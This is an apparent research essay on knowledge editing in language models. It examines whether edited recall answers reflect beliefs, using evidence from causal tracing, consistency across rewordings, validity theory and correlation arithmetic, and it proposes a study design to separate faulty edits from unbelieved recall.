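1. Before the edit, the model has a belief about the tower's city. This belief produces the recall answer and shapes the answers to questions about consequences.
2. If so, changing the belief changes both kinds of answer, provided the model knows the connecting facts and can combine them.
3. The edit changed the recall answer but not the answers about consequences.
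4. So either the edit changed the recall answer without changing the belief, or step 1 is wrong and there was no such belief.

The controls for multi-hop questions can test whether the proviso in step 2 holds. Even if it does, the result doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities in step 4. If the edit bypassed the belief, the model still believes the tower is in Paris and answers "France" for that reason, while the altered weights produce "Rome" in response to the recall prompt. If there was no belief, the model had separate tendencies to answer "Paris" to one prompt and "France" to the other, and the edit replaced only the first. Both possibilities predict the same answers, so repeating the experiment on more facts wouldn't help.

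In either case, the edited model answers "Rome" without believing that the tower is in Rome. A model can therefore answer a recall question correctly without believing the answer. For example, the model that Gao and colleagues finetuned on false facts almost always gave the new fact but usually failed the questions that depended on it.

Failures on these tests show that a model can recall a fact without believing it, but not how often this happens in unedited models. If an unedited model recalls 100 facts, the editing results are compatible with it believing 95 of them or 30. Many editing methods target a single prompt, while ordinary training text usually states a fact in many wordings and often mentions its consequences. That is a reason to expect models to believe more of the facts they recall from training than of those inserted by editing, at least for facts that appear often in the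 training text.

### What the causal account of validity requires

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that for a test to be valid, the attribute it measures must exist, and variations in that attribute must cause variations in the scores. They conclude that researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

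The two possibilities in step 4 lead to different verdicts under this account. If the model has no belief about the tower's city, the recall question has no belief to measure and fails the first condition. If the edit bypassed a real belief, the question may still meet both conditions. Holding a lit match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, but the thermometer would be a bad instrument only if such interference were common in ordinary use.

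An edit that changes only the recall answer doesn't show that the recall question is valid. To show that, a researcher would need to change the belief and check whether the recall answer follows. This is difficult because training that changes the belief may also train the recall answer directly. One option is to train the model only on consequences of the new belief, such as directions to the tower from Rome's metro stations, and then ask which city the tower is in. If the model answers "Rome", the recall answer responds to information the model learned without being trained directly on that answer.

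The causal account also explains why a belief has to be a common cause. Freiesleben points out that a model's different behaviours generally don't cause one another. When a model answers two separate questions, saying "Paris" to one doesn't make it say "France" to the other. If the answers depend on each other at all, they do so through something inside the model that affects both. (Written reasoning is an exception, because the model can read its own earlier answer.)

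Freiesleben thinks that when measurements conflict with the theory that links them, researchers studying language models should often suspect the benchmark first. In an editing study, however, the editing method may also be at fault, and there is independent evidence that it is.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Some of that evidence comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). They asked whether edits work best in the layers where a fact seems to be stored. They identified those layers with causal tracing, the method that had guided the design of ROME.

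Causal tracing starts by adding random noise to the subject's name, which usually makes the model lose the answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but copies in vectors from the clean run at a few neighbouring layers. With $v$ for the copied vectors, the tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

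$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{P(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r,v)-P(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)}{P(o\mid s,r)-P(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)}$$

If the copied vectors raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that these layers carry the information.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. Yet many of the facts seemed to be stored outside the early and middle layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. At most layers, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect at that layer and the edit's success was close to zero, and at layer 6 it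 was slightly negative (−0.13).

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This is a somewhat weak test of tracing, because nearly all edits outside the last layer worked and little variation remained to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

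They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit can change the model's answer to a recall question while leaving the original information in place, and a question about a consequence might still draw on that information. This makes it more plausible that an edit can change an answer without changing the underlying belief.

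The experiment doesn't show that this is why consequences fail to change, since Hase and colleagues tested rewordings and neighbouring subjects but not consequences. A direct test would compare the portability of edits made where tracing finds the fact with that of edits made elsewhere. Tracing also measures only how well the model recovers the answer to a recall prompt, so it can find the information behind that answer but can't show that the answer rests on a belief.

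### How consistent are unedited facts?

If a model also fails on unedited facts when the question changes, the same failure after an edit is weak evidence against the editing method. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested an earlier generation of models for such failures on unedited facts. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", and had models fill in the missing object from a list of candidates.

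BERT-large, a model from 2018, was right on 48.1% of facts with the standard pattern, but on only 29.5% with every pattern. It gave the same answer to both patterns in 61.1% of pairs. Consistency alone doesn't prove knowledge, since a baseline that always chose the most common object for a relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, repeated the exercise with 13 newer models that wrote free-form answers. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, and the researchers dropped rewordings that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. The table gives percentages for two sets of factual questions. The last column shows how often the majority answer across wordings was not correct when the answer to the original wording was.

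| Model and questions | Right, original wording | Right, average over wordings | Right on every wording | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 11.2 |
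| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 21.1 |

Most of the changes don't show up in the averages. When SimpleQA questions were reworded, GPT-4.1 lost correct answers on about 4.3% of all questions and gained them on about 4.4%, so its accuracy hardly moved. Of the questions it got right in the original wording, it got only about two-thirds right in every wording.

In some of these failures, the model declines to answer rather than contradicting itself. When the researchers reworded the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers, and the share it declined to answer rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. A model that declines may have less confidence in the same answer. The rewordings were also imperfect, since human annotators agreed that two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases. One faulty rewording is enough to stop a question from counting as right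 on every wording.

Larger models were generally more consistent, and written reasoning helped on average but not everywhere. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B lost 4.4% of its correct TruthfulQA answers, compared with 10.7% without it. On SimpleQA it lost 40.6% with reasoning and 32.6% without, although it had answered only a few dozen of those questions correctly. Models are also inconsistent on multiple-choice questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a minority of models consistently chose the same answer across a question and five rewordings.

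On this evidence, edited facts don't seem unusually sensitive to wording. Yang and colleagues' realistic scores for ROME on Llama-3-8B imply that between 74% and 96% of the successful zsRE edits also worked when the question was reworded. Faghih and colleagues' figures imply that unedited Llama-3-8B kept 68% of its correct answers on SimpleQA and 79% on TruthfulQA when questions were reworded. This comparison gives no reason to blame the editor for failures on reworded questions, though it doesn't show that edits are more robust, because the two studies used different questions.

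There is less evidence about consequences. Unedited GPT-J failed most of the MQuAKE questions even though it could recall each fact in the chain, so recall is an imperfect guide to consequences even without editing. But the shortfall was much larger after editing.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, examined related facts in unedited models. They took 2,000 questions, such as who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana), and wrote about eight further questions around each answer. They then scored how well the model knew the whole neighbourhood. With $\hat p_0$ for the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and $\hat p_i$ for the same share on each of $m$ related questions,

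$$S=\hat p_0\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i^{\,1/m}.$$

Suppose the model always answers the main question and seven of eight related questions correctly, but gets the eighth right only one time in ten. The score is then $0.1^{1/8}$, or 0.75.

Xu and colleagues then considered only questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and added text in which other speakers gave or hinted at a wrong answer. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of questions with the highest neighbourhood scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed the same pattern. Correct answers therefore held up better when the model knew the neighbouring facts better, a difference that the identical recall scores did not show.

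Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of structured belief, but familiarity could also produce it. If the training text mentions Viana often, the model may have firmly memorized many separate facts about him.

They also argue from Bayes' theorem that coherent answers make a structured belief much more likely than isolated memorization. Whether they do depends on how common structured beliefs are in the first place:

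$$\frac{P(\text{belief}\mid\text{coherent answers})}{P(\text{no belief}\mid\text{coherent answers})}=\frac{P(\text{coherent answers}\mid\text{belief})}{P(\text{coherent answers}\mid\text{no belief})}\times\frac{P(\text{belief})}{P(\text{no belief})}$$

Suppose a belief produces coherent answers 80% of the time and separate memories produce them 10% of the time. Coherent answers then multiply the odds that a recalled fact rests on a belief by eight. If only one recalled fact in nine rests on a belief, the odds start at one to eight, and a coherent set of answers raises them only to even.

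### Why average scores aren't validity coefficients

High efficacy with low portability doesn't show that the two measures are uncorrelated. Average scores aren't enough to calculate a correlation, and when efficacy is close to 100%, the correlation has to be small whatever is happening in the model.

Suppose that 96% of edits change the recall answer and 35% change the answer to a consequence question. With $p_R$ and $p_C$ for these shares and $p_{RC}$ for the share of edits that change both, the correlation between the two pass/fail scores is

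$$\phi=\frac{p_{RC}-p_R\,p_C}{\sqrt{p_R(1-p_R)\,p_C(1-p_C)}}.$$

The correlation is highest when the consequence never changes without the recall answer. For 100 edits, the results would then be:

| | Consequence changed | Consequence unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Recall answer changed | 35 | 61 |
| Recall answer unchanged | 0 | 4 |

So $p_{RC}$ is 0.35, and

$$\phi_{\max}=\frac{0.35-0.96\times0.35}{\sqrt{0.96\times0.04\times0.35\times0.65}}=\frac{0.014}{0.0935}\approx0.15.$$

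A psychologist who found a correlation of 0.15 between two tests would normally conclude that they measure different things. Here, 0.15 is the highest correlation possible, even though every changed consequence comes with a changed recall answer.

The data are also weak evidence about whether recall and the consequence are related. If they were independent, we would expect the consequence to change in 1.4 of the four edits where recall failed, compared with none if the correlation were at its maximum. A hundred edits are too few to distinguish these cases reliably. Keeping only successful edits, as RippleEdits does, makes $p_R$ equal to 1. The correlation is then undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

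Researchers can still learn from successful edits by comparing the consequences with one another. Suppose each edit has two consequence questions, and the model answers each correctly after half of the edits. If a single state determines both answers, the model should get both right after about half of the edits, compared with only a quarter if the answers are independent. Correct answers would cluster somewhat anyway because some subjects are easier than others, so researchers need to do the same calculation for unedited facts.

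### Correlations across models

Recent work on construct validity uses correlations to address a different question. Freiesleben proposes that researchers first state which capabilities should be related, then build benchmarks for them and check the correlations across all the models on a leaderboard. In his example, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores but be independent of emotional-intelligence scores.

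Such correlations show whether models that do well on one test also do well on another, but not whether two answers depend on each other inside one model. If three models correctly answer 20%, 50% and 80% of a set of questions about cities, and the same shares of questions about the corresponding countries, the correlation across the models is perfect. But the model that scores 50% on both sets might get both questions right for only a quarter of the facts, as one would expect if its answers about cities and countries were independent.

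Model size can easily produce correlations of this kind. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a large sample of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The usual statistical method from psychology, which looks for a few hidden factors behind many scores, found a dominant factor that seemed to reflect little more than size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. This approach removed the size factor and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size.

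This correction is useful for comparing models' overall scores, but it can't show whether a model's recall answer about the Eiffel Tower shares a cause with its answer about the tower's country. To find that out, a researcher has to change something in one model and record both answers for the same fact.

### A study that could decide

A better study would test every fact with every combination of question type and editing method. The researcher could start with 400 facts that a model recalls correctly and pair them by relation, by how often the subject appears in text, and by how confidently the model answers. The researcher would then edit one fact in each pair, using a fresh copy of the model each time, and leave the other unchanged as a control. False edits may fail partly because they are false, so the study would also insert true facts that the model doesn't know, such as recent election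 results.

The questions for each fact would include the recall item, a rewording, a true-or-false statement, several consequences and an attribute that should stay the same. The methods should differ as much as possible. They could include ROME at an early layer, ROME at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact, finetuning on direct questions, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). SDF affected a wide range of tasks in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but here the documents would state the fact without any of the consequences being tested.

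Efficacy shouldn't be close to 100% throughout. The researcher could stop some edits early, when the new answer's probability reaches 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and check whether the consequences change in step. The score for each item could be the change in the log ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's, which retains more information than pass or fail. For fact $f$, question type $q$ and method $m$, a simple statistical model of this score is

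$$y_{fqm}=\mu+a_f+b_q+c_m+(ab)_{fq}+(ac)_{fm}+(bc)_{qm}+e_{fqm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $a_f$, $b_q$ and $c_m$ describe how much easier or harder a given fact, question type or method is than average. The paired terms describe particular combinations, and $e_{fqm}$ is the residual. If consequence questions fail after ROME but not after training on documents, $(bc)_{qm}$ will be large, which suggests the editor is the problem. If they fail with every method, $b_q$ will be low. If a particular edit succeeds or fails on all its questions together, $(ac)_{fm}$ will be large, as one would expect if those answers share a state.

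The control facts were not edited, so the researcher compares them by how often the model answers their consequence questions correctly. The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes when the model answers the recall question correctly.

| Consequences of edited facts | Consequences of true controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after some methods, right after others | Mostly right | Some methods make bad edits |
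| Wrong after every method | Mostly wrong | Recall is a poor guide to consequences even for ordinary facts |
| Wrong after every method | Mostly right | Undecided: every edit may be bad, or the model may have memorized the true consequences separately |
| Right after every method | Mostly right | Recall and consequences probably share a state |

To resolve the undecided case, the researcher could test consequences that the training text is unlikely to state, such as which of two little-known buildings is further north. If the model answers these correctly for true facts, it probably didn't memorize each answer separately, and the edits are probably at fault. If it fails on them but passes controls for the reasoning step, it probably memorized its correct answers about the more familiar consequences.

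Gao and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-32B include parts of this design. On plausible updates, AlphaEdit and finetuning on direct questions both changed most of the recall answers, but only finetuning also changed most of the consequences. The model and the test questions were the same, so AlphaEdit's failures must come mostly from the edit. On false edits, portability was low for every method that didn't train on multi-hop questions, although the unedited model could answer the same questions correctly for the original facts. This is the undecided case, and they didn't test whether the model had worked out the original answers or memorized them.
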